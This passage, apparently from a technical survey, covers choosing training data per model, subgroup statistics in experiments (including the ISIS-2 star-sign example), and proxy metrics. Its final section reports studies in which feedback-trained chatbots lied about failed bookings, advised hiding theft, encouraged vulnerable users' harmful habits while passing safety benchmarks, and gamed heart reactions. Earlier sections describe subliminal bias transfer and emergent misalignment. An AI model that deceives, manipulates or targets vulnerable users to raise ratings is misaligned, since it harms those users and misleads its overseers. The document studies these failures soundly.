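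| Choice of teacher | Average score of the five students |
|---|---|
| A random teacher for each student | 44.8 |
| The best single teacher for everyone | 50.4 |
| The best teacher for each student, chosen with hindsight | 50.7 |

Finding a good teacher gains 5.6 points over choosing one at random, and matching teachers to students adds at most another 0.3. Which of two teachers is better can depend on the student. DeepSeek-R1's data was 4.9 points better than Nemotron-Super's for the largest student but 3.4 points worse for the smallest. This crossover matters little because the best single teacher, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, did better than Nemotron-Super for all five students and better than DeepSeek-R1 for all but the largest, where it was only 0.3 points behind.

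Yang and colleagues also devised a measure of fit, the rank-surprisal ratio, which favours answers that are new to the student but not bewildering. For each token (a word or part of one), they take its rank among the student's predictions and its surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gave it. The ratio for a whole answer is

$$\frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k},$$

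and lower is better. A token with a 5% chance that ranks second would score $2/3.0 = 0.67$ on its own. A token with a 90% chance scores $1/0.105 = 9.5$ because it teaches the student little, and one with a 0.1% chance that ranks fortieth scores $40/6.9 = 5.8$ because it is too strange.

Averaged across the five students, the ratio's ranking of the teachers had a correlation of 0.86 with the student's actual results. The average results of the other four students predict each student's ranking about equally well, with a correlation of about 0.90. The ratio is useful because it requires no training runs, but it doesn't show that students need different teachers. When Yang and colleagues used it to choose among six teachers, the choice was the same for all five students.

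They also used the ratio to choose one answer per problem from all the teachers' solutions. This gave an average score of 51.3, 0.9 points more than the best single teacher. GRAPE's rule, which measures fit by likelihood alone, worked badly for long reasoning. It averaged 45.1, compared with 44.0 for randomly chosen answers and 48.5 for answers chosen by an AI judge that rated quality without any information about the student.

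A method can also select different data for different models without any model benefiting from the difference. *InstructDiff* (2026) found that its selections overlapped by 60–64% between models from the same family, but by only 15–20% between models from different families. The method keeps a tenth to a fifth of the data, so the overlap between families is about what random selection would produce. The selections clearly depend on the model family, but the overlap doesn't show that a model would do worse if trained on another family's selection.

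### Side effects that depend on the model

Training data can also have effects that the developer didn't want, and these vary greatly between models. In subliminal learning, a developer tells a teacher model to love cats, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and trains a student model on those numbers alone. The student then often names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues, who reported this in 2025, concluded that the teacher and student must be made from the same base model for this to happen.

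Most later experiments suggest that a shared base model matters, but they differ on whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They counted a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was. With the same small Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

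Skills can transfer in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. This raised letter-counting accuracy by 16.8 points in a student that shared the teacher's base model, but a Nemotron student reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

With a single data set, the models differ in the size of the effect. A crossover, where the better data set depends on the student's model, appears when the developer can choose between two teachers. Suppose one biased teacher is made from model P and another from model Q, and the developer wants to train a student on number sequences from one of them without passing on the bias. A student made from P would be safer with data from the teacher made from Q, and vice versa. Choosing data this way isn't a reliable safeguard with ordinary text, which can carry a bias between different models.

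The training method can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one student model on the same 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on (a rank-1 LoRA adapter). Nief and colleagues had reported that the bias was strongest with medium-sized adapters. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, or step size, separately for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapters transferred the bias best. If an experiment trains every model the same way, an apparent difference between models may therefore be due to a poorly chosen setting.

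Emergent misalignment is a more serious side effect, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it harmful in general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained copies of GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure or insecure code, with two seeds for each open model. An AI judge then scored the models' responses to 240 prompts from 0 to 10 for alignment.

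Training on insecure code lowered the rating of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, by 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. Qwen3-235B's rating fell by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Three other models showed a clear effect with only one seed, and the remaining seven showed no clear effect with either. The effect grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67), but this trend depended on a few models with over 200 billion parameters.

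The models again differ mostly in effect size. Only one of the 13, GPT-OSS-20B, was rated higher after training on insecure code, by 0.97 points, which is weak evidence of a crossover. If only alignment matters, every model should get secure code. But a developer who wants a model that can write insecure code, perhaps to test a security tool, might accept a small loss of alignment but not a large one. The insecure data could then be right for small models and wrong for large ones, just as a price can create a crossover in routing. Stopping the training earlier may be a better solution. In five of the seven runs that produced the problem, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without developing it.

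### Changing the data during training

A developer can also adjust the data while the model is training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a bandit whose options are six subjects, including maths, programming and tables. At each step, the bandit picks a subject, trains the model on a batch of questions from it and computes a score:

$$S = \beta L + (1 - \beta)\, T.$$

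$L$ is high when the model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, and so has something to learn. $T$ measures whether training on one subject also helps with the others. If a training step changes the model's weights by $-\eta g$, its error on subject $j$ changes by about $-\eta \langle g, g_j \rangle$, where $g_j$ is the gradient for that subject. The step therefore helps with subject $j$ when $g$ and $g_j$ point in similar directions. The bandit gives more weight to subjects with high scores but keeps exploring the others.

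The method raised average accuracy across 14 tests by 1.6 to 2.8 points compared with simpler schedules, on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. It gave less weight to maths, which transferred poorly. Training on maths had raised scores on simulation questions by only 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 for training on tables.

This differs from a bandit that serves users, because every batch changes the one model being trained, so each batch's effect depends on all the earlier ones. The bandit learns a good schedule for one run, not a rule for the next model. Its lead over fixed schedules also doesn't show that Qwen and Llama need different schedules. Testing that would require training each model on the other's schedule.

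*Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) uses current ability more directly, by giving each student model a placement test of 100 questions. One version of the method selects the data again before each training pass, because examples that suited the student at the start may no longer do so.

### What four models reveal about a fifth

Copying works only if the developer can afford to train the model more than once. For a very large model, the developer may have to rely on results from other models, usually smaller ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that this often works. Changes in training data had similar effects on the prediction errors of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the larger models took 175 times as much computing power to train. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, a developer who tested both data sets on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen would have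 chosen short solutions, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 13.7 points lower with those than with the other data set.

Distinct models are also scarce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used the latest suitable open model from each of four major families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and added four more models from two of those families. Related models share much of their design and training, so a developer would learn less from these eight than from eight unrelated models.

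Suppose a developer tests short and long solutions on four models, with three seeds for each combination, for a total of 24 runs. The results below are invented averages over the three seeds.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Short | Long | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-small | 3 | 34 | 30 | −4 |
| Q-small | 3 | 29 | 27 | −2 |
| P-large | 14 | 52 | 58 | +6 |
| Q-large | 14 | 50 | 54 | +4 |

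If the standard deviation of scores between seeds is 1.5 points, each difference has a standard error of $1.5\sqrt{2/3} \approx 1.2$. The effects on three of the four models are clearly not due to chance, and the direction of the effect appears to reverse with model size.

A fifth model is another matter. The four differences average +1, with a standard deviation $s$ of 4.8. If the fifth model comes from the same population and the effects follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for its difference is

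$$1 \pm 3.18 \times 4.8 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 1 \pm 17,$$

or from −16 to +18. The factor of 3.18 is large because four models give only a rough idea of how much models vary. Extra seeds hardly help, since even an unlimited number would narrow the interval only to about ±16. Treating the 12 pairs of runs as 12 independent models would give a much narrower interval, but it would be wrong.

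Knowing the fifth model's size helps, but the developer still can't be sure which data set is better. If the model has 3 billion parameters, the results for the two small models suggest a difference of −3, with an interval from about −10 to +4. Size also might not be the reason for the pattern. If each model's better data set were random, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that both small models did better with one data set and both larger models with the other.

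The developer would need about 15 models of each size, or 180 runs, to bring the whole interval for a small model below zero, if the added models varied as much as these. There may not be that many distinct models. Training copies of the fifth model itself takes only six runs, three on each data set, and measures its effect to within about 2.4 points.

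## Testing a rule when subgroup results are noisy

Suppose the two writing styles were equally good for everyone, with a success rate of 64%, and the company divided its 3,000 users into ten equal groups. Each group's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. The largest of the ten estimates would on average be 1.54 standard errors above zero, or 8.5 points, slightly more than the real effect on novices in the original example. If the company gave each group the style that did better in that group, the rule would seem to beat the best single option by about 1.5 points on the same data, even though its true gain would be zero.

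This is selection bias. The estimate for a group picked at random is right on average, but the estimate for the group that looks best is too high. The bias grows quickly with the number of groups. If the company divided the same users into 100 groups, the best-looking one would typically show a benefit of about 44 points.

Significance tests have a similar problem. Ju and Aral tested 25 personality pairings for each outcome. With 25 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an estimate must be about 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This limits false positives, but it makes the estimates that pass even more exaggerated. In a group of 300 users, an estimate must exceed 10.9 points to pass even an uncorrected test, including when the true effect is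 only 4 points.

### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning about subgroups comes from a trial of heart attack treatments. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*, randomly assigned 17,187 patients to aspirin or a placebo, and separately to streptokinase, which dissolves clots, or a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin patients had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo instead. Aspirin cut the odds of vascular death by 23%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

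The group then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% for people born under Gemini or Libra (standard error 13) and to cut them by 28% for everyone else (standard error 5). A table from CTSU, the Oxford unit that coordinated the trial, lists 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with the placebo for those two signs. Subtracting these from the trial totals leaves 654 and 869 for the other ten signs.

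If someone had planned to compare these two signs with the rest, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.002. But Gemini and Libra aren't adjacent in the zodiac, and the twelve signs form 66 possible pairs. Correcting for that choice raises the p-value to about 0.13. If an analyst reports the comparison without mentioning the search, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

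Medical subgroups in the same trial were just as misleading, and more dangerous than star signs because a doctor might act on them. Aspirin seemed not to reduce deaths among diabetics or among people who had already had a heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the one between star signs. The ISIS-2 group doubted both results. There were weak signs of the opposite pattern for diabetics in a different trial. Among people with an earlier heart attack, aspirin clearly prevented further attacks; 38 of 1,454 patients had another attack with aspirin, compared with 66 of 1,483 with the placebo.

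Some subgroup findings deserve more trust. The researchers had decided in advance, in the trial's protocol, that it was especially important to compare the effect of streptokinase at different delays before treatment. The drug cut the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within four hours, compared with 16% and 21% in the two later groups. When the researchers combined six trials, they again found a larger benefit from early treatment.

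### Do the effects differ at all?

Before the writing company trusts a rule, it should check whether its model of the effects has found any real differences. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, developed a test that works with any machine-learning method. The company splits its users at random and trains a model on one half to predict each person's effect, $S(x)$. On the other half, it fits the regression

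$$Y = \text{controls} + \beta_1\,(A - e(X)) + \beta_2\,(A - e(X))\,(S(X) - \bar S) + \text{error},$$

weighting each user by $1/[e(X)(1 - e(X))]$. As before, $A$ is 1 for users who got the supportive style, and $e(X)$ is the probability of getting it. $\bar S$ is the average prediction. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the average effect, and the slope $\beta_2$ estimates

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\tau(X),\, S(X))}{\text{Var}(S(X))}.$$

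The slope is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are unrelated to the true effects. Suppose the model predicts effects of +0.20 for novices and −0.15 for experienced users, but the true effects are +0.08 and −0.06. The slope is then $0.14/0.35 = 0.4$. The predicted difference between the groups is in the right direction but two and a half times too large.

The company can also sort the second half of its users by predicted effect, divide them into equal groups and measure the actual effect in each. The table shows two invented results, one for a model that works and one for a model that has only fitted noise.

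| Users, by predicted effect | Predicted effect | Measured effect, useful model | Measured effect, useless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Second fifth | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Middle fifth | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Bottom fifth | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Slope $\beta_2$ | | 0.52 | 0.03 |

With 300 users in each fifth, the difference between the top and bottom fifths has a standard error of about 8 points. The useful model's 21-point difference is therefore convincing, while the useless model's 3-point difference could easily be chance.

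Good software can produce a model that predicts differences where none exist. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and a treatment that had no effect. A random forest trained on half of them still predicted effects that varied from person to person. The test correctly found no evidence of differences, and using the regression to correct the predictions cut their typical error by 68%.

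A slope near zero doesn't prove that everyone responds alike, because the model may have missed real differences. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that this can happen with many covariates and a small sample, as when a company has a long questionnaire and few users.

The result also depends on how the users are split, and an analyst could keep splitting until the answer looks good. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random splits and report the median estimate. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they also double the median p-value to guard against false positives, so a median of 0.02 counts as 0.04. If there is no effect, each split has a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 0.025, so on average 2.5% of the splits fall below it. The chance that at least half of them do is therefore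 at most 5%, however similar the splits are. Imai and Li (2025) object in a published comment that repeating the analysis takes too much computing time when the models are complex.

### Does the ranking predict who benefits?

A company may have a ranking of its users but no prediction of the size of each effect. It might, for instance, plan to offer the supportive style first to those who have finished the fewest long pieces. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, test such rankings on data that played no part in creating them. For the share $u$ of users at the top of the ranking, they calculate how far the average effect exceeds the average for everyone:

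$$\text{TOC}(u) = \mathbb{E}[\,\tau(X) \mid \text{top share } u\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\tau(X)\,].$$

The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, combines these differences into one number:

$$\text{RATE} = \int_0^1 \alpha(u)\,\text{TOC}(u)\,du.$$

The weight $\alpha(u)$ determines which part of the ranking counts most in the RATE. Setting $\alpha(u) = 1$ emphasises the very top, which works best when only a few people benefit, while $\alpha(u) = u$ works better when effects vary across most of the population. With either weight, the RATE is zero if the ranking is unrelated to the effects.

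In the table above, the average effect across all users is −0.004. For the useful model, the average effect is therefore 0.104 higher than this in the top fifth of users and 0.079 higher in the top two fifths. With equal weights, the RATE is 0.061 for the useful model and 0.004 for the useless one. In practice, the company replaces each user's unknown effect with the difference between their doubly robust scores. To estimate the standard error, it recalculates the RATE many times, each time with a new random half of the users.

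Yadlowsky and colleagues found a clear failure when they tested five rankings on 9,069 patients from SPRINT, a trial of intensive treatment for high blood pressure. The treatment itself cut the risk of serious cardiovascular events by 25%. The rankings included a causal forest, other statistical models and two standard scores for the risk of heart disease. The researchers trained the models on a different trial to avoid overfitting.

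| Ranking | RATE | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | 1.64 | −4.05 to 7.34 |
| Cox regression | 4.27 | −2.05 to 10.59 |
| Random forest predicting risk | 3.47 | −3.55 to 10.49 |
| Framingham risk score | 2.48 | −2.83 to 7.80 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 2.11 | −4.23 to 8.45 |

All five estimates are positive, but every interval includes zero. Picking the Cox regression because it has the highest estimate would repeat the star-sign mistake. The intervals are also wide, so a ranking could still be useful even though the trial was too small to confirm it. The models may also have performed worse because everyone in the trial used for training had type 2 diabetes and nobody in SPRINT did. But that can't explain why the two standard scores, which already existed, did no better.

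Neither of these tests can detect a crossover, so a company needs to go beyond them. If the supportive style became 15 points better for everyone, the slope and the RATE would stay the same. But the effects for the useful model in the earlier table would then range from +0.04 to +0.25, and everyone should get the supportive style.

### Does the rule beat the best single option?

This test measures the gain directly. For $n$ users whose data the company did not use to build the rule $\pi$, the estimated gain over a single option $a$ is

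$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat\Gamma_i(\pi(X_i)) - \hat\Gamma_i(a)\Big],$$

where $\hat\Gamma_i$ is the doubly robust score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the terms in brackets divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The rule fails if the confidence interval includes zero or any gain too small to pay for the extra cost of running it.

In the writing example, the whole gain over all-direct comes from novices. With 3,000 new users, 1,200 of them novices, an estimated gain of 0.032 has an interval from 0.010 to 0.054. If the company instead builds the rule on half of its original 3,000 users and tests it on the other half, the interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.063. The company then has only a 52% chance of confirming a real gain of 0.032. The charity experiment passed this test comfortably because its gain was more than three standard errors above zero.

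The company also has to choose the right baseline. Its two configurations have values of 0.640 and 0.636, which are too close for a trial of this size to show which is better. If the company compares the rule only with all-supportive, and that happens to be the worse option, it will overstate the gain. Requiring the rule to beat both options is safer.

Each set of test users is best used to test only one rule. If the company tries ten worthless rules on the same users and keeps the winner, selection bias returns. If the ten results were independent, the winner would seem to gain about 1.5 standard errors, or 1.7 points with 3,000 test users. The company can instead use the first set of data to choose among the ten rules, then run the test only on the rule it chooses.

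### Does every group gain?

A rule can raise the average and still make some groups worse off. Most research on this problem concerns prediction, and compares a personalised model that uses attributes such as age and sex with a generic one that doesn't. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex to the model cut its overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it by 2.8 points for men under 30 and by 2.6 points for women over 60. The model adjusted for age and sex separately, so it couldn't represent a combined effect that differed from the sum of the two.

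The losses were about one extra mistake among 49 young men and three among 123 older women. The same groups also did worse on the test data, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but such small numbers are weak evidence by themselves.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for a personalised model. Each group should do at least as well with the personalised model as with the generic one, and at least as well with its own version as with any other group's. If both conditions hold, people have no reason to lie about their group. With eight groups, the first condition takes 8 tests and the second takes 56, and Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni correction.

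Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, focus on the group that gains least:

$$\gamma = \min_{g}\,\big[\text{error of generic model in } g - \text{error of personalised model in } g\big].$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, at least one group is worse off. One experiment used models trained on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, and tested them on 24,720 people. Using sex, race and immigration status cut the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%, yet six of the eight groups did worse. The overall improvement came from the two groups of white men, one of which made up 60% of the sample. The largest loss was 2.8 points, among 667 non-white men.

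For an assignment rule, $\gamma$ is the smallest gain over the best single option in any group. Groups that keep the best single option gain exactly zero, so the company only has to test the groups it switches, which under the experience rule are just the novices.

### How many groups a sample can support

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a limit on any test that tries to distinguish a model that harms some group from one that improves accuracy by at least $\epsilon$ in every group. With $d$ groups of $m$ people each, there are always cases in which the test's error is at least

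$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(1 + 4\epsilon^2)^{m/2}.$$

The error here is the chance of approving a harmful model plus the chance of rejecting a good one, so a coin flip scores 100%. (The paper defines it as the average of the two, but then it couldn't reach the 97% that the paper reports.)

With 50,000 people and a required gain of 1 percentage point, three yes-or-no attributes make eight groups of 6,250. The formula then gives a negative minimum error, so it doesn't rule out a good test. Four attributes make 16 groups of 3,125, and the error is at least 53%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore conclude that a sample of this size supports at most three attributes. Even with data on all 8 billion people alive, the minimum error rises from 13% with 18 attributes to 97% with 19.

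Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derived a tighter limit. To keep the average of the two error rates below 25%, equivalent to a sum of 50%, each group needs at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(1 + 2^k)}{\ln(1 + \epsilon^2)}$$

people, where $k$ is the number of yes-or-no attributes. By this formula, two attributes and a 1-point gain already require about 64,000 people, so a sample of 50,000 supports only one attribute. The table shows the minimum total sample for different numbers of attributes and gains.

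| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | 8-point gain | 4-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 340 | 1,400 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,800 | 11,000 | 176,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 17,500 | 70,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 million | 4.4 million | 71 million |

These figures describe a worst case in which the two models disagree about every person. If they disagree about only a tenth of people, the required sample is about a tenth as large. This reduction applies when a company compares two routers on stored queries, because it can grade both answers, but not in a trial where each user gets only one style. In such a trial, the difference between a novice's two scores has a variance of about 0.96, close to the worst case of 1, so the table is about right for the writing company.

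Even then, the table gives a minimum, and an ordinary test needs more users. If 32 groups each gain 8 points, the company needs about 81,000 users for an 80% chance of showing at the 5% level that all of them gain. It doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because every group must pass its own test for the claim to hold. It would need one to identify which groups gain.

Cornelis and colleagues applied their limit to hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will stay more than three days. They considered adding age and race to the model, which made four groups, and required a gain of at least 0.2 points. In a test on 13,337 patients, accuracy rose by 0.3 points overall but fell by 2.2 points among the 696 younger non-white patients, or about 15 fewer correct predictions. No test of that size could reliably settle whether every group gained, because the formula requires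 at least 1.6 million patients.

When the data can't show whether switching a group to a new option would help or harm it, the decision depends on the company's default. Suppose a group has 60 users, so its estimated effect has a standard error of nearly 13 points. A company that requires evidence of benefit will switch the group only if the estimate is above about +21 points. A company that requires evidence of harm will switch it unless the estimate is below about −21. Almost every small group gets the best single option under the first policy and the new one under the second. Monteiro Paes and colleagues require evidence of benefit in their test, which makes sense when people give up private information in return for a better service.

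### Naming the groups in advance

Researchers can get more out of a limited sample by preregistering their study, which means publishing their groups, outcome and tests before they see the results. This fixes the number of comparisons, so they can't test all 66 pairs of star signs and report only one. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration require preregistration for subgroups in medical trials. They found that 76 of 189 randomised trials in top economics journals reported at least one subgroup analysis.

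Preregistration also makes tests more powerful. If the writing company names experience as its subgroup in advance, it can use all 3,000 users for the test and has a 97% chance of detecting that the effect differs between novices and experienced users. If it instead uses half of the users to choose which subgroup to test, the chance drops to 79%, even if its model selects experience.

Chernozhukov and colleagues object that considering only preregistered groups wastes a lot of information. Their example is a vaccination programme in India, where they had no theory about which villages would respond best. Their plan named gender and broad types of village data, such as assets and attitudes to immunisation, and left the rest to machine learning. They recommend naming in advance any difference that seems important and using split samples to search for others. The writing company could likewise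 preregister experience and treat any other difference it finds as a hypothesis for the next trial.

### Shrinkage

Another way to get more from a small group is shrinkage, the compromise mentioned earlier that moves each group's estimate $\hat\tau_g$ towards the overall average $\bar\tau$:

$$\tilde\tau_g = w_g\,\hat\tau_g + (1 - w_g)\,\bar\tau, \qquad w_g = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_g^2}.$$

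Here $s_g$ is the group's standard error and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. To estimate $\sigma^2$, the company subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the group estimates. If the estimates vary no more than chance would explain, the estimate of $\sigma$ is zero and every group gets the overall average. The ISIS-2 group treated the star signs this way. They recommend estimating an outlying subgroup's effect with methods that give more weight to the overall result than to the subgroup's own data.

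Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 points, the overall average is −0.4 points, and three groups of different sizes each have an estimated effect of +15 points.

| Users in the group | Weight on its own estimate | Estimate after shrinkage | Chance that supportive is really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.14 | +1.8 | 65% |
| 300 | 0.45 | +6.5 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | +13.3 | over 99% |

If the true effects follow a bell curve with this spread, shrinkage also removes the selection bias, so the best-looking group's estimate is no longer too high on average.

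But shrinkage often doesn't change which style looks better. The overall average here is close to zero, so the supportive style still looks better for all three groups, and only the last column shows how little is known about the smallest one. Shrinkage affects the decision more when one style is clearly better overall. If the average effect were −10 points, the group of 60 would have an adjusted estimate of −6.5 and should keep the direct style, while the group of 3,000 would still switch to the supportive one.

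The advice from ISIS-2 therefore only partly applies to AI models. Aspirin clearly worked, and it was reasonable to assume it helped most kinds of patient at least a little. There is no similar reason to think that either a blunt or a supportive assistant suits nearly everyone.

### When pooling hides a harmed minority

Pooling treats several small groups as one, which is like shrinking each group's estimate all the way to their shared average. This can hide harm to one of the groups. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 novices write in a second language, and the supportive style's long explanations lower their success by 10 points. The style raises the other novices' success by about 9 points, so the average for novices is still +8 and the rule passes every test above. Shrinking the 60 users' estimate towards the novice average would also hide the harm. Even if their own estimate were exactly −10, the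 adjusted one would be about +5.5.

Analysing this group separately is also unreliable. If the company chose whichever style its estimate favoured, it would still choose the wrong one about 21% of the time. It would also wrongly deny the supportive style to about 26% of equally small groups that gain 8 points from it. On average, pooling does better unless more than about a fifth of such groups are really harmed. Giving everyone the best single option doesn't avoid the problem, because that pools all users. In the writing example, it gives novices a style that is 8 points worse for them.

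This reply is about averages, though, so it won't satisfy the people who write in a second language. A company that has a specific reason to fear harm to a group should collect enough data to check. Detecting a 10-point loss takes about 750 second-language writers, who make up only 2% of users. An ordinary trial would have to enrol nearly 38,000 people to include that many, but the company could recruit them separately. The ISIS-2 group made a similar exception for patients with a clear medical reason not to take aspirin. They expected aspirin to work in the same direction for everyone else.

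## When a rule relies on proxies

The tests in the previous section don't check what the outcome and the survey answers actually measure, so a rule can pass all of them and still be bad for the people it targets. The ratings it raises may have little to do with whether anyone got help. The survey answers may reveal information the company never asked for, such as class or disability, and users may change their answers once they know what each answer gets them.

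### Ratings that are easy to raise

Suppose the writing company adds a configuration that praises every draft and compares it with the direct one. This time it has no grader and counts a thumbs-up as success. Most users find the praise useless, but a tenth of all users badly want reassurance. The numbers are invented, and the company never sees the last two columns.

| Users | Share | Thumbs-up, direct | Thumbs-up, praise | Accepted drafts, direct | Accepted drafts, praise |
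|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 90% | 60% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| Want reassurance | 10% | 50% | 80% | 64% | 44% |

A rule fitted to thumbs-up ratings gives the praise to the second group. Thumbs-up rise from 59% to 62%, there is a clear crossover, the gain holds up on new users, and no group's ratings fall. But accepted drafts fall from 64% to 62%, entirely because the success rate drops by 20 points among the people who wanted reassurance.

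If $R$ is the rating and $Y$ the real benefit, the effect on ratings is

$$\tau_R(x) = \tau_Y(x) + \delta(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ is how much more the option changes the rating than the benefit. For the people who want reassurance, $0.30 = -0.20 + 0.50$. A rule that looks for a large $\tau_R$ finds people who benefit, and it also finds people whose ratings are easy to raise. More ratings won't separate the two, because they only make the company surer of $\tau_R$.

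Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on feedback can lead a model to identify such people even when nobody set out to find them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

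When every simulated user rewarded bad replies, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. If a booking tool failed, the model told the user the booking had gone through. When a pharmacist was thinking of taking medication to sell for gambling money, the model said this was only borrowing and gave advice on hiding the theft.

Few real users would reward this, so Williams and colleagues then split the users in their therapy-style chats into two groups. Vulnerable users had profiles describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly even when it was bad for them. The rest were described as independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

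The trained model in this experiment is itself an assignment rule, although nobody estimated a CATE. The covariate is the user's profile, the options are encouragement and caution, and the outcome is the rating. To maximize the average rating, the model has to give each kind of user the reply that kind rates highest, and training pushed it in that direction. The same logic gives novices the supportive style, but here it is applied to the wrong outcome. Making the vulnerable group smaller leaves fewer examples to learn from, but the group still rates the same reply highest. In a service with a million users, a 2% group is still 20,000 people.

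As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats barely declined. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before each training round. This often helped, but in the booking chats the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking instead.

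Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model scored the same after training as before. A likely reason is that the test prompts contained no sign of a vulnerable user, so the model behaved as it did with the other 98%. In some cases, adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward encouragement. The largest model they tried, Gemma 2, had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find a small group of exploitable users if there is one, but it doesn't estimate how many real users are exploitable.

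### What real users reward

Later studies with real users support parts of this account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained versions of a chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of replies. In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts got 28% more, about 28 extra per 100,000 replies. Its score on a separate helpfulness measure fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye needlessly, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

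The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A company that used hearts to decide who should get this version would therefore start with people in emotional conversations.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. This doesn't show that training for hearts brings people back, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1, gives an example of a proxy failing to predict engagement. According to a model of users' preferences, version 12 won more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell when real users got it. The developers noticed because they measured engagement separately.

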